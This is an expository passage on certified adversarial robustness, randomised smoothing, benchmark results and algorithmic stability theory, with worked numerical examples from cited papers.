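This method is difficult to apply to language models. Most of them are transformers, networks built around *attention*, an operation that lets the representation of each word depend on the other words. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have designed substitutes that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks.

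The software that issues certificates can also be wrong. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found faults in the reference code for one certification method. In a demonstration, the code certified a model as robust on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, although an even larger share had adversarial examples within the certified distance. More generally, a common procedure for estimating L approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, the estimate is too small and the certified radius too large.

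### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* provides a certificate without using knowledge of a network's internal structure. It makes many copies of an input, adds Gaussian noise to each, runs the original classifier on them, and returns the most common answer. The certificate applies to the new classifier defined by this vote, not to the original one.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common class and p_B the probability of the second most common. The certified radius is

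r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the two converted values are about 1.28 and −1.28, so

r = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64

Brau and colleagues show that this formula follows from the margin rule. After conversion by Φ⁻¹, each class's score has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, so the gap between two scores changes by at most 2/σ per unit of distance. Dividing the gap by 2/σ gives the formula.

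The result holds for the threshold model. If the input is 6.64 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the noisy number falls below the threshold of 6 about 10% of the time. The vote is therefore 90% to 10%, and the certified radius of 0.64 equals the distance from the input to the threshold.

If the probabilities stayed the same, doubling the noise would double the radius. In practice they change, because a noisier image is harder to classify and the vote becomes closer. The probabilities also have to be estimated by sampling, so a certificate has a small chance of being false. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report in *LipNeXt* that existing methods usually keep this chance below 0.1%, which takes thousands to tens of thousands of model runs per image. As a result, most researchers have evaluated smoothing on no more than 1,000 images.

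### What replaces distance for text

A change to text has no obvious size, unlike a change to a number. One option is to measure it by *edit distance*, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Brau and colleagues describe a method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that extends Lipschitz certificates to a distance of this kind, so the certified radius is a number of edits.

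Edit distance does not track meaning well. Replacing one letter turns "the payment is now due" into "the payment is not due", whereas a paraphrase can change almost every word and keep the meaning. Instead of a ball, a tester can specify a set T of answer-preserving perturbations and require

f(t(x)) to give the same answer as f(x), for every t in T

*Paraphrases* change the wording of a question. *Format* changes affect features such as spacing, capital letters, or whether the facts appear in a list or a table. *Order* changes rearrange parts whose sequence should not matter, such as the options in a multiple-choice question. A tester who reorders the options has to compare the content of the chosen options instead of their letters, because the right answer may have moved from A to C.

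How much a test can establish depends on the set of changes being tested. Four answer options have only 24 possible orders, so a tester can try them all and doesn't need bounds on the model's output. Nobody can list every paraphrase, so failing to find one that changes the model's answer doesn't prove that none exists, just as a failed attack on an image doesn't prove that every attack would fail. Someone also has to check that each paraphrase preserves the correct answer.

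When a model chooses its words partly at random, its answer to a reworded question may change because of the new wording or by chance. The tester should therefore also repeat the original question to see how often the answer changes without rewording. The same problem arises in tests of language-model agents.

### Results on image benchmarks

The most extensive results are for image classifiers. Researchers usually scale pixel values to lie between 0 and 1 and measure input perturbations in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, so a limit of 8/255 lets every value change by up to 8 of the 255 steps in a standard image file. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values.

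In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected attack results from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The certified results come from Hu and colleagues and from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025). CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones.

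| Images | Limit on the input perturbation | Evidence | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Attack | 75.28% | 93.6% | Bunzel |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | Attack | 87.28% | 95.51% | Bunzel |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Attack | 44.78% | 75.13% | Bunzel |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | Attack | 62.12% | 78.80% | Bunzel |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | Certificate | 62.7% | 79.8% | Lai and colleagues |
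| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Certificate | 35.3% | 52.0% | Lai and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | Certificate | 81.7% | 92.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | Certificate | 55.8% | 92.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | Certificate | 41.2% | 57.0% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | Certificate | 22.4% | 41.0% | Hu and colleagues |

Hu and colleagues' results apply to networks with a limited Lipschitz constant, so they do not show the limits of what other methods, such as randomised smoothing, can certify.

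On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the best accuracy under attack is more than twice the certified accuracy, but the figures belong to different models. Lai and colleagues also report that the model with 35.3% certified accuracy has 35.7% accuracy under attack. Its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, so its certificates are nearly exact. Its score is low mainly because the model classifies only 52% of unaltered images correctly. The model with the best accuracy under attack has no certificate, so its 75.28% is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

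Results for different kinds of perturbation are not interchangeable. One network in Lai and colleagues' comparison has a certified accuracy of 70.6% for an ℓ2 limit of 36/255, but its accuracy falls to 21.0% under attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The second limit allows much larger changes, since altering all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, twelve times the first limit.

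Certified accuracy has improved recently. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, the best earlier network trained with extra computer-generated images reached 78.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, with 87.2% clean accuracy. Their own network scored 3.4 points higher in certified accuracy and 5.5 points higher in clean accuracy, but it had more than seven times as many parameters. On ImageNet at the same radius, certified accuracy rose only from 40.7% to 41.2%.

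Accuracy under attack has changed less. The newest model on the leaderboard that Bunzel used dates from 2024. Bunzel ranks MeanSparse first on CIFAR-10, while *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* ranks a model by Bartoldson and colleagues first. Brau and colleagues, writing in October 2026, also treat that model's 74% as the best result. It was trained on 300 million generated images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Its developers estimated that performance would level off at around 90%, and that closing the remaining gap would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

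Models without adversarial training do better on unaltered images. Bunzel gives their best accuracies on such images as 99.5% for CIFAR-10 and 91.0% for ImageNet, compared with 93.6% and 78.80% for the models most robust to ℓ∞ attacks. Some of this difference comes from different network designs, and researchers disagree about whether the rest is unavoidable.

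## Stability of a learning algorithm

Algorithmic stability concerns changes to the training set, usually the removal or replacement of one example, whereas attacks and certificates concern changes to the input of a trained model.

The midpoint procedure learned from 2, 4.5, 7.5 and 9, so there are four possible deletions.

| Deleted example | New threshold | Inputs that get a different answer | Expected error of the new model |
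|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | None | 10% |
| 4.5 | 4.75 | 4.75 to 6 (12.5%) | 2.5% |
| 7.5 | 6.75 | 6 to 6.75 (7.5%) | 17.5% |
| 9 | 6 | None | 10% |

On average, a deletion changes the answer for 5% of inputs. Deleting 4.5 causes the largest change and also improves the model, because the new threshold is closer to 5. Measures of stability include every change, whether it makes the model better or worse.

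### The average case and the worst case

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, define several kinds of stability. Let S∖i be the training set without its i-th example, and let ℓ(f, z) be the loss of model f on a case z, which consists of an input and its label. An algorithm A has *hypothesis stability* β if, for every i,

average over S and z of |ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S∖i), z)| ≤ β

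It has *uniform stability* β if the same difference is at most β in every single case:

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S∖i), z)| ≤ β for every S, every i and every z

Uniform stability is the stricter condition. Replacing an example amounts to deleting it and adding another, so under uniform stability a replacement changes the loss by at most 2β.

In a two-class task with a loss of 0 or 1, the loss changes exactly when the answer does, so the 5% in the example is the average change in loss for one particular training set. Hypothesis stability also averages over random draws of the training set. For a large training set, this average is tiny. If n examples are spread at random between 0 and 10, neighbours lie about 10/n apart, so deleting one of the two examples next to the threshold moves it by about 5/n and changes the answer for about 0.5/n of inputs. Only two of the n possible deletions have any effect,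 so the average is roughly 1/n², or one in 100 million for 10,000 examples.

Under uniform stability, however, the algorithm has the worst possible value, β = 1. At an input of 5.5, deleting 4.5 changes the answer from 0 to 1 and the loss from 1 to 0. Collecting more examples does not reduce β, because the definition covers every training set and every input. Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that under this loss β can only be 0 or 1, and that it is 0 only for an algorithm that always returns the same function.

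*Nearest-neighbour* classification, which gives an input the majority label among the k closest training examples, shows the same contrast. Deleting a training example can change the answer for an input only if the example is one of those k neighbours, so the answer at a random input changes with probability at most k/n, where n is the number of training examples. With k = 1, however, the deletion can reverse the answer at inputs very close to the deleted example.

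Both definitions compare two models produced by the same algorithm, so they describe the algorithm rather than either model. For example, an algorithm that ignores its training data and always returns a threshold at 6 has a β of 0. The midpoint procedure returns the same threshold on the four examples, but its β is not 0, so the two algorithms can't be told apart by inspecting the threshold.

#### Why the theory uses continuous losses

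The 0-or-1 loss jumps when a score crosses zero, however small the movement, so Bousquet and Elisseeff use a loss that falls gradually. Write the labels as −1 and 1 and let F(x) be the model's score, whose sign gives its answer. The loss is 1 if the answer is wrong, 0 if it is right and the score is at least γ from zero, and 1 − |F(x)|/γ if it is right but the score is closer to zero. If deleting a training example never moves any score by more than b, it never changes this loss by more than b/γ.

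For the threshold model, the score is the input minus the threshold. Deleting the example at 4.5 raises every score by 1.25, so with γ = 5 the loss changes by at most 0.25. This stability comes with a higher training error. All four examples are on the right side of the threshold at 6, but all lie within 5 of it, and their average loss is 0.5.

A continuous loss isn't enough to make the midpoint procedure uniformly stable. Suppose all but one of the examples with label 0 are at 0 and the last is just below 5. Deleting that last example moves the threshold by almost 2.5, however large the training set is. β can shrink as the data grow only if no single example has that much influence.

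### From stability to expected error

Uniform stability matters because it limits the generalisation gap. For a loss between 0 and 1, Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

R ≤ R_S + 2β + (4nβ + 1) · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here R is the expected error of the model that the algorithm returns, and R_S is its training error. The examples must be independent draws from the same distribution as the new cases.

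The first of the proof's two steps bounds the average gap. A training example z_i and a new case z′ come from the same distribution, so the average loss on z_i after training on it equals the average loss on z′ after z′ replaces z_i in the training set. The average gap is therefore the average difference between two losses on z′, one from a model trained without z′ and one from a model trained with it. The two training sets differ by one replacement, so this difference is at most 2β.

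The gap could be small on average but large for some training sets. The second step bounds the probability of a large gap with *McDiarmid's inequality*, which applies to any quantity calculated from n independent examples. If replacing one example never changes the quantity by more than c, the probability that it exceeds its average by ε or more is at most exp(−2ε²/(nc²)). Here the quantity is the gap. Replacing one example changes the expected error by at most 2β and the training error by at most 2β + 1/n, where the 1/n comes from the replaced example's own loss, so c is 4β + 1/n. Setting the exponential equal to δ and solving for ε gives the last term of the bound.

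That term approaches zero as n grows only if β falls faster than 1/√n. Bousquet and Elisseeff call an algorithm stable when β falls as 1/n.

The bound limits the gap, not the error itself. The algorithm that always returns a threshold at 6 has a β of 0, and so does one that always returns a threshold at 10, even though that threshold is wrong for half of all inputs.

### Why regularisation gives stability

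Many algorithms choose the model that minimises the average training loss plus a penalty on large parameters. This is called *regularisation*. For a linear model with weights w, the algorithm minimises

average training loss + λ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped or flat, with no separate dips) and changes by at most σ per unit change in the score, and that no input is longer than κ. One example contributes 1/n of the average loss, so deleting it changes the slope of the whole objective by at most σκ/n at any point. The penalty makes the objective curve upwards at a rate of at least 2λ in every direction. In a bowl that steep, a change in slope of σκ/n can move the lowest point by at most σκ/(2λn). Moving the weights by that much changes a score by at most κ times as much, and the loss by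 at most σ times the change in the score. Hence

β ≤ σ²κ² / (2λn)

Bousquet and Elisseeff prove this for a wider family that includes *support vector machines*, which are classifiers trained to separate classes by a large margin. The proof depends on the curvature of the penalty, and a penalty designed to set many weights to exactly zero lacks that curvature.

For λ = 0.1, n = 10,000 and σ = κ = 1, β is at most 1/2,000, or 0.0005. Their bound for support vector machines, which uses the gradual loss with γ = 1, is

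R ≤ R_S + κ²/(λn) + (1 + 2κ²/λ) · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

At 95% confidence this gives

R ≤ R_S + 0.001 + 21 × 0.0122 ≈ R_S + 0.258

The expected error is thus at most about 26 percentage points above the training error. This is a weak guarantee for 10,000 examples, and lowering this bound to 5 points would take about 265,000 examples. The average gap accounts for 0.1 of the 26 points, while about 24.5 come from the 4nβ in the allowance for unlucky training sets.

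A stronger penalty tightens the bound. With λ = 1, the difference falls to 3.7 points, but the stronger penalty also keeps the weights small, so the model may fit its training data badly. With λ = 0.01, the difference is 247 points, which guarantees nothing. The result also doesn't cover algorithms that can add a constant offset to every score without penalty. A movable threshold is such an offset, and Bousquet and Elisseeff left open whether they could include one.

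They conclude more generally that a uniformly stable algorithm cannot simply minimise its training error and has to tolerate some mistakes on the training set. Weaker forms of stability are less restrictive. In *Statistical Learning*, Mukherjee, Niyogi and colleagues (2004) showed that such stability is sufficient for the gap between training error and expected error to vanish. For algorithms that do minimise training error, they showed that it is both necessary and sufficient for the expected error to approach the lowest that the available models can achieve.

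#### Sharper bounds

Vitaly Feldman and Jan Vondrák showed in 2018 and 2019 that the allowance for unlucky training sets was larger than necessary. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2020), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, improved their result further. With C standing for a constant that does not depend on n, β or δ, the gap is at most

C · (β · ln n · ln(1/δ) + √(ln(1/δ) / n))

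This bound improves on the old one in how it scales with more data, since it multiplies β by only ln n instead of about √n. A stability of 1/√n is now enough to make the gap vanish, whereas the 2002 bound is useless at that level. In the example, the expression in brackets is 0.031 for λ = 0.1 and about 0.16 for λ = 0.01. Because C may be well above 1, these values do not guarantee gaps of at most 3 and 16 percentage points.

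The same paper proves a lower bound showing that the inequality behind the result is the best possible, up to a logarithmic factor, unless one assumes more about the algorithm than uniform stability. The square-root term would remain even for a perfectly stable algorithm, because the training error of a fixed model depends on which examples are drawn.

### Stochastic gradient descent

The regularisation argument relies on the algorithm finding the exact minimum. Neural networks usually learn by *stochastic gradient descent*, which picks one example or a small batch at random, moves the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss on it, and repeats. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2016) bounds the stability of stochastic gradient descent, using a definition of stability for randomised algorithms similar to the definitions of Elisseeff and colleagues.

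They compare two runs that make the same random choices on training sets that differ in one example. At each step, both runs almost always pick an example that the two sets share. If the loss is convex and smooth and the step is not too large, this step cannot move the two sets of parameters further apart. With probability 1/n, the runs reach the example that differs. Each can then move by at most αG, where α is the step size and G limits the steepness of the loss, so the distance between them grows by at most 2αG. Adding this up over T steps, and multiplying by G to convert distance into loss, gives

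expected change in loss ≤ (2G²/n) · (α_1 + α_2 + … + α_T)

With n = 10,000, G = 1 and a constant step size of 0.01, one pass through the data gives a bound of 0.02 and ten passes give 0.2. Here a short training run keeps the bound small, as the penalty did earlier, which explains the paper's title.

#### Limits for deep networks

The loss of a deep network is not convex in its parameters, so even a step on an example that both training sets contain can push the parameters of two runs further apart, and these effects compound. Hardt, Recht and Singer prove a bound for this case, but it requires step sizes that shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t is the step number. Engineers usually keep the steps much larger for much longer.

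Small differences do compound during training. When Summers and Dinneen changed a single initial parameter by one bit, the resulting networks disagreed on many test images, and replacing an example disturbs training far more than that. This disagreement is compatible with the bound because Hardt, Recht and Singer average the loss over the algorithm's random choices before comparing the two training sets. Individual runs may disagree widely while these averages stay close.

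*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2017) raises a more serious difficulty. Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels. The networks reached zero training error, but their expected error on new photographs was 90%, because random labels from ten classes cannot be predicted better than chance. The average gap between the two errors cannot exceed 2β, so β must be at least 0.45 for this way of training. Uniform stability covers every possible training set, so the same β applies when the labels are correct and the gap is small. To explain the small gap, a theory has to use some property of the real data as well as the algorithm.

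Explanations based on the size of the set of possible models have a similar problem. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) conclude in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that, after much investigation, it is still unclear whether these explanations apply to practical neural networks, with meaningful results on both sides.

### Testing stability from outside

If nobody can prove that an algorithm is stable, one can still test it by training it with and without an example and comparing the results. *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (Kim and Barber, 2022) works out how much such tests can establish. The tester may run the algorithm on any real or invented data and query the resulting models, but may not look at how the algorithm works.

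Uniform stability is no use as a target here, because it covers every possible dataset. Kim and Barber instead call an algorithm stable if removing one of n random training examples rarely changes the prediction at a random new input by much:

P(|prediction with n examples − prediction with n − 1| > ε) ≤ q

They keep the algorithm's random choices the same in both runs, so the divergence that Summers and Dinneen found would be evidence that a neural network is unstable.

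The simplest test divides the available labelled data into κ separate training sets of size n. For each set, the tester trains twice, once on all n examples and once without the last, and compares the two predictions at a fresh input. If the difference exceeds ε in few enough of the κ comparisons, the tester declares the algorithm stable. Suppose that the tester wants to declare an unstable algorithm stable with probability at most α, whatever the algorithm and the data. For a perfectly stable algorithm, the probability of passing is then

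α / (1 − q)^κ, up to a maximum of 1

With α and q both at 10%, a perfectly stable algorithm passes 11% of the time if κ is 1, 29% of the time if κ is 10, and every time only if κ is at least 22. With q at 2.5% and α at 5%, a tester needs 119 comparisons that show no large change, by the same arithmetic that required 119 conversations without a failure for the customer-support system. Each comparison uses up a whole training set and takes two training runs, so for n = 10,000 the tester needs 1.19 million labelled examples and 238 training runs.

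Kim and Barber proved that no black-box test with the same protection against false approval can exceed this probability, even by reusing the same data in thousands of different combinations, provided that inputs and labels can take a continuous range of values. The reason is that a stable algorithm can be altered to return a ruined model whenever one particular number appears in its training data, and the data source can be altered so that this number occasionally turns up. The altered algorithm is unstable on the altered source, but a tester with limited data will probably never see the number and so cannot distinguish this case from the original. Knowing that the algorithm returns only simple models, such as linear ones, barely helps, because the hidden rule is in the algorithm rather than the model.

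How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. A researcher with 50,000 examples can test whether an algorithm is stable when trained on 500. But some statistical methods, such as those that calculate error margins for predictions by leaving out one example at a time, assume stability at the full size of the training set. Then κ is 1, and the test is hardly better than chance. Being able to read the algorithm helps a great deal. For a regularised linear model, for example, an engineer can use the formula for β instead of the test.

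### How much predictions change after retraining

In practice, people usually retrain on a new batch of data, which changes much of the training set at once, rather than deleting a single example. For a regularised linear model, the theory also covers this case. Deleting one example changes the score at any given input by at most β. An inequality that Bousquet and Elisseeff take from Steele uses this to limit the variance of that score across independent training sets to 2nβ². With n = 10,000 and β = 0.0005, the standard deviation is at most about 0.07. Two people who train on separate samples should therefore get similar scores and disagree mainly about inputs close to the decision boundary.

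No useful β is known for ordinary neural networks, so researchers measure the disagreement directly. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) did this in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, using small networks on nine chemistry and materials datasets of 304 to 4,658 training examples. They trained each network on a *bootstrap*, a sample of the same size as the training set, drawn from it with replacement, which contains about 63% of the original examples. Two bootstraps share about 40% of the original examples, so swapping one bootstrap for another changes the training data far more than deleting one example does. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and compared all 45 pairs.

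The accuracies of two networks differed by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but the networks disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test cases. On BACE, a dataset for predicting whether molecules are biologically active, accuracy was about 78% and typically differed by 1.8 points, while 16.1% of the molecules changed class. When two networks disagree on a two-class problem, one of them must be right, so these changes nearly cancel out in the accuracy figures, but they can still affect which molecules a chemist decides to make. More data did not reliably reduce disagreement, since the networks disagreed on 15.2% of the test cases in the largest dataset.

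Averaging models can reduce the disagreement, depending on what varies among them. Prastalo and Jablonka tried three methods that average over parameters while keeping the data fixed, including one that combines five networks with different starting parameters. These changed the rate of disagreement by between −22.3% and +12.5%. *Bagging*, which averages networks trained on different bootstraps, reduced it by 40% to 54% with five networks and no loss of accuracy, but required five times as much computation. Their own method trains two networks together on different bootstraps and penalises disagreement between them. On BACE, it lowered the rate from 16.1% to 5.7%.

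Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, offer a theoretical reason why combined models can agree. Let f_1 and f_2 be two models that predict numbers, let f̄ be their average, and let MSE be the mean squared error. Then

average of (f_1 − f_2)² = 2 · (MSE(f_1) + MSE(f_2) − 2 · MSE(f̄))

If two models disagree a lot, their average must be much more accurate than they are. So if averaging would bring little improvement, they already largely agree. Suppose both models have a mean squared error of 0.10. If their average has an error of 0.09, the mean squared difference between their predictions is 0.04. If it has an error of 0.099, the difference is only 0.004.

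Eaton and colleagues apply this to *stacking*, in which an algorithm trains k models and then learns the best weighted combination of them. The expected squared difference between two independently built combinations is at most four times the improvement in error from using 2k models instead of k. An engineer can therefore keep doubling k until the error stops falling. The researchers prove similar results for gradient boosting, regression trees and neural networks, but for networks they assume that training finds nearly the best network of a given size, which nobody can guarantee. Models that agree closely on scores can also disagree on labels, since scores of 0.49 and 0.51 fall on opposite sides of a cutoff at 0.5.

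The same difficulty affects small ensembles, which average the predictions of a few models. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) studies the *Rashomon effect*, in which equally accurate models give different answers to the same question. It notes that two small ensembles built in the same way can still disagree where the average score is near the cutoff. To measure how stable an ensemble's answer is, the paper takes the distance of the average score from 0.5 and subtracts the average amount by which the individual models' scores move when the input changes slightly. In its experiments with fine-tuned language models, larger ensembles made decisions closer to those of the full set of equally accurate models. The paper also warns that models may agree on a wrong answer.

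Two algorithms can both be very stable and still produce models that disagree. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, trained two linear models to infer temperature from different but overlapping sets of air-quality sensors. The models had similar errors in both the training period and a later one, but the difference between their readings varied systematically with the temperature. Algorithmic stability does not measure this kind of disagreement, because it only compares the results of the same algorithm on slightly different training data.

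## How robustness and stability differ and where they meet

Two deliberately useless algorithms show that a stable learning algorithm can return a fragile model, and that an unstable one can return a model whose output is the same for every input.

### Neither implies the other

Suppose again that the inputs are numbers between 0 and 10. The *oscillating algorithm* ignores its training set and always returns the same model, whose output switches between 0 and 1 each time the input increases by 0.001. The algorithm has a uniform stability β of 0, like the one that always returns a threshold at 6, but adding 0.001 to an input flips its model's answer.

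The *first-label algorithm* reads the label of the first training example and returns a model that gives this label to every input. The model is robust at every input, for any radius. But replacing the first example with one that has the other label changes every answer, so β is 1 under the 0-or-1 loss.

Only one example matters here, so deleting an example at random would rarely do any harm. A small change to the algorithm can make many examples matter. Suppose it counts the training examples labelled 1 and returns "always 1" if the count is odd and "always 0" if it is even. Deleting any example labelled 1 then reverses every answer, however large the training set is, and the model is still perfectly robust.

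Ordinary algorithms are often both robust and stable to some degree, because the same design choice can produce both properties. One example is a linear support vector machine with the penalty λ‖w‖². Setting all the weights to zero would give a loss of 1 and no penalty, so the weights the algorithm chooses must satisfy λ‖w‖² ≤ 1. Moving an input by a distance d therefore changes the score by at most d/√λ. The bound on β also has λ in its denominator, so a stronger penalty tightens both limits. A stronger penalty does not necessarily increase the distance between inputs and the decision boundary, since shrinking every weight by the same factor leaves the boundary where it was.

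### Xu and Mannor's algorithmic robustness

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, proposed a property that resembles robustness but, like stability, limits the generalisation gap. They call an algorithm *(K, ε)-robust* if one can divide all possible labelled cases into K cells such that, for every training example s and every case z in the same cell,

|ℓ(A(S), s) − ℓ(A(S), z)| ≤ ε

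The number ε may depend on the training set, but the cells may not.

In *majority voting*, for example, the inputs might be numbers from 0 to 10, divided into ten intervals, and each input gets the most common training label in its interval. With two possible labels, splitting each interval by correct label makes 20 cells. All cases in a cell have the same correct label and get the same prediction, so they have the same loss and ε is 0.

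#### From cells to the generalisation gap

Suppose the loss lies between 0 and M, and the training examples are independent draws from the distribution of new cases. Let p_i be the probability that a new case falls in cell i, and n_i the number of training examples in that cell. The expected error is the average loss in each cell, weighted by p_i and summed over the cells. Xu and Mannor convert the expected error into the training error in two steps, bound how much each step can change the value, and add the two bounds.

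They first replace each weight p_i with n_i/n, the cell's share of the training set. No loss exceeds M, so this changes the total by at most M · Σ|n_i/n − p_i|.

Next, they replace the average loss in each cell with the losses on the training examples there, which turns the total into the training error. By the definition of algorithmic robustness, this replacement changes the total by at most ε.

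It remains to limit Σ|n_i/n − p_i|, which measures how badly the training set represents the cells. This sum is twice the largest discrepancy for any group of cells, and K cells can form 2^K groups. For a single group, the probability of a discrepancy of at least t/2 is at most exp(−nt²/2). Adding up over all the groups gives

P(Σ|n_i/n − p_i| ≥ t) ≤ 2^K · exp(−nt²/2)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t completes the proof. With probability at least 1 − δ,

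|R − R_S| ≤ ε + M · √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n)

For K = 100, ε = 0.05, M = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is

0.05 + √((138.6 + 6.0) / 10,000) ≈ 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.17

The expected error is within about 17 percentage points of the training error. Nearly all of the square-root term comes from the number of cells, so raising the confidence level would barely widen the bound. Reducing the bound to 10 points with the same cells would take about 58,000 examples.

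Smaller cells usually give a smaller ε but increase K, and with M = 1 the bound is uninformative unless there is an average of at least 1.4 training examples per cell. This is a severe restriction for inputs with many dimensions, since halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture already produces 2^3072 cells.

In one dimension, however, the method can work where uniform stability doesn't. The midpoint procedure has a β of 1 under the 0-or-1 loss, so its uniform-stability bound is useless. A version of Xu and Mannor's theorem allows some training examples to break the condition and adds their share, multiplied by M, to the bound. With 10,000 examples, 50 intervals and two labels, the only exceptions are the examples in the same interval as the threshold, about 2% of the total. They add 0.02 to the 0.12 from the rest of the bound. This guarantees a gap of at most 0.14,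 though the true gap is far smaller.

#### Two models or two cases

Xu and Mannor distinguish algorithmic robustness from stability. A stable algorithm produces similar models from nearly identical training sets, while algorithmic robustness requires a single model to perform about equally well on a training example and on a case close to it.

Even when Xu and Mannor's condition holds, an attacker could flip the model's answers with a small change to the input. Majority voting is (20, 0)-robust, yet an input of 2.9999 may get a different answer from 3.0001, because the two lie in different intervals. The condition covers only cases that share a cell with a training example, whereas a certificate covers everything within some distance of an input, wherever that input lies.

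A cell can contain inputs that are far apart. For the oscillating algorithm, put every case that its model gets right in one cell and every case that it gets wrong in another. This division is allowed because the algorithm returns the same model for every training set. All the losses in a cell are equal, so the algorithm is (2, 0)-robust, although a change of 0.001 in the input flips its answers. The first-label algorithm is also (2, 0)-robust, with one cell for each correct label. With 10,000 examples, the theorem limits each algorithm's gap to about 3 percentage points, even though the first returns a fragile model and the second is unstable.

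An implication in the opposite direction holds if the loss itself changes slowly, by at most c times the distance between any two cases. Dividing the cases into cells of diameter γ then gives ε = cγ, provided that finitely many cells cover all the cases. The Lipschitz constants used for certificates can therefore also limit the generalisation gap. Xu and Mannor apply this to neural networks by multiplying together a limit for each layer, which has the same drawback as before. For the ten-layer network in the earlier example, an ε of 0.05 would require cells only 0.00005 wide.

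#### A necessary condition for a vanishing gap

Xu and Mannor also prove that a weaker form of their property is both necessary and sufficient for the gap to vanish. An algorithm is *weakly robust* on a growing training set if its average loss on almost every possible set of n new cases exceeds the training error by at most an amount that shrinks to zero. "Almost every" means that the probability of drawing an exceptional set goes to zero as n grows.

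If an algorithm is weakly robust, its expected error cannot stay above its training error, because the exceptional sets are too improbable to contribute much to the average. Conversely, if it is not weakly robust, then for infinitely many values of n, a set of n new cases has a real chance of an average loss well above the training error. For large n, that average is almost certainly close to the expected error, so the expected error must also be well above the training error.

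The result holds for any learning algorithm with a bounded loss, whereas the equivalence Mukherjee and colleagues proved for their form of stability applies to algorithms that minimise training error. *Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* (Bellet, 2012) extends the result to algorithms that learn a measure of similarity from pairs of examples.

Weak robustness depends only on the average loss on a large set of new cases, not on cells or distances. For large n, that average is nearly the expected error, so the condition comes close to restating that the gap vanishes. It does not require a model to withstand any perturbation of its input, or even to be good, since the first-label algorithm satisfies it while being wrong half the time. The proof therefore supports a more modest reading than Xu and Mannor's conclusion that robustness is "a fundamental property for learning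 algorithms to work".

### Lasso

Lasso, a widely used method for linear regression, shows that even a useful algorithm can have either robustness or stability without the other. It minimises the average squared error plus c times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This penalty tends to set many weights to exactly zero, which makes the model *sparse*, meaning that it depends on only a few features.

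Lasso is robust in more than one sense. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, showed that it gives the best weights against an adversary who tampers with the training inputs. The adversary may add a disturbance of length at most c_i to the list of values for feature i. With weight w_i on that feature, the disturbance can increase the length of the list of prediction errors by at most c_i|w_i|. An adversary who lines up every disturbance with the existing errors achieves all these increases at once, so

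worst-case length = original length + Σ c_i|w_i|

Minimising the right-hand side is a form of Lasso that uses the Euclidean length of the error vector instead of the average squared error. The two forms give the same solutions once c is adjusted.

Lasso is also algorithmically robust. Let Y be the average squared label in the training set. Zero weights would give an average squared error of Y and no penalty, so the weights that Lasso chooses have a total absolute value of at most Y/c. If no feature or label changes by more than γ, the absolute prediction error changes by at most

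ε = (Y/c + 1) · γ

With Y = 1, c = 0.5 and cells 0.02 wide, ε is 0.06. Xu and Mannor's theorem applies, but its bound may be weak because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features.

Lasso is not uniformly stable. Suppose that a dataset contains the same sensor reading in two columns, and that Lasso gives the reading a total weight of 0.9. The penalty is the same whether this weight goes on column 1, on column 2 or partly on each. Suppose we then add one example in which column 1 contains 0, column 2 contains 1 and the label is 0. Lasso now puts the whole 0.9 on column 1, because that predicts the new example perfectly. If we delete the example, Lasso may put the whole 0.9 on column 2 instead and predict 0.9 for the same case. The change is just as large with a million other examples.

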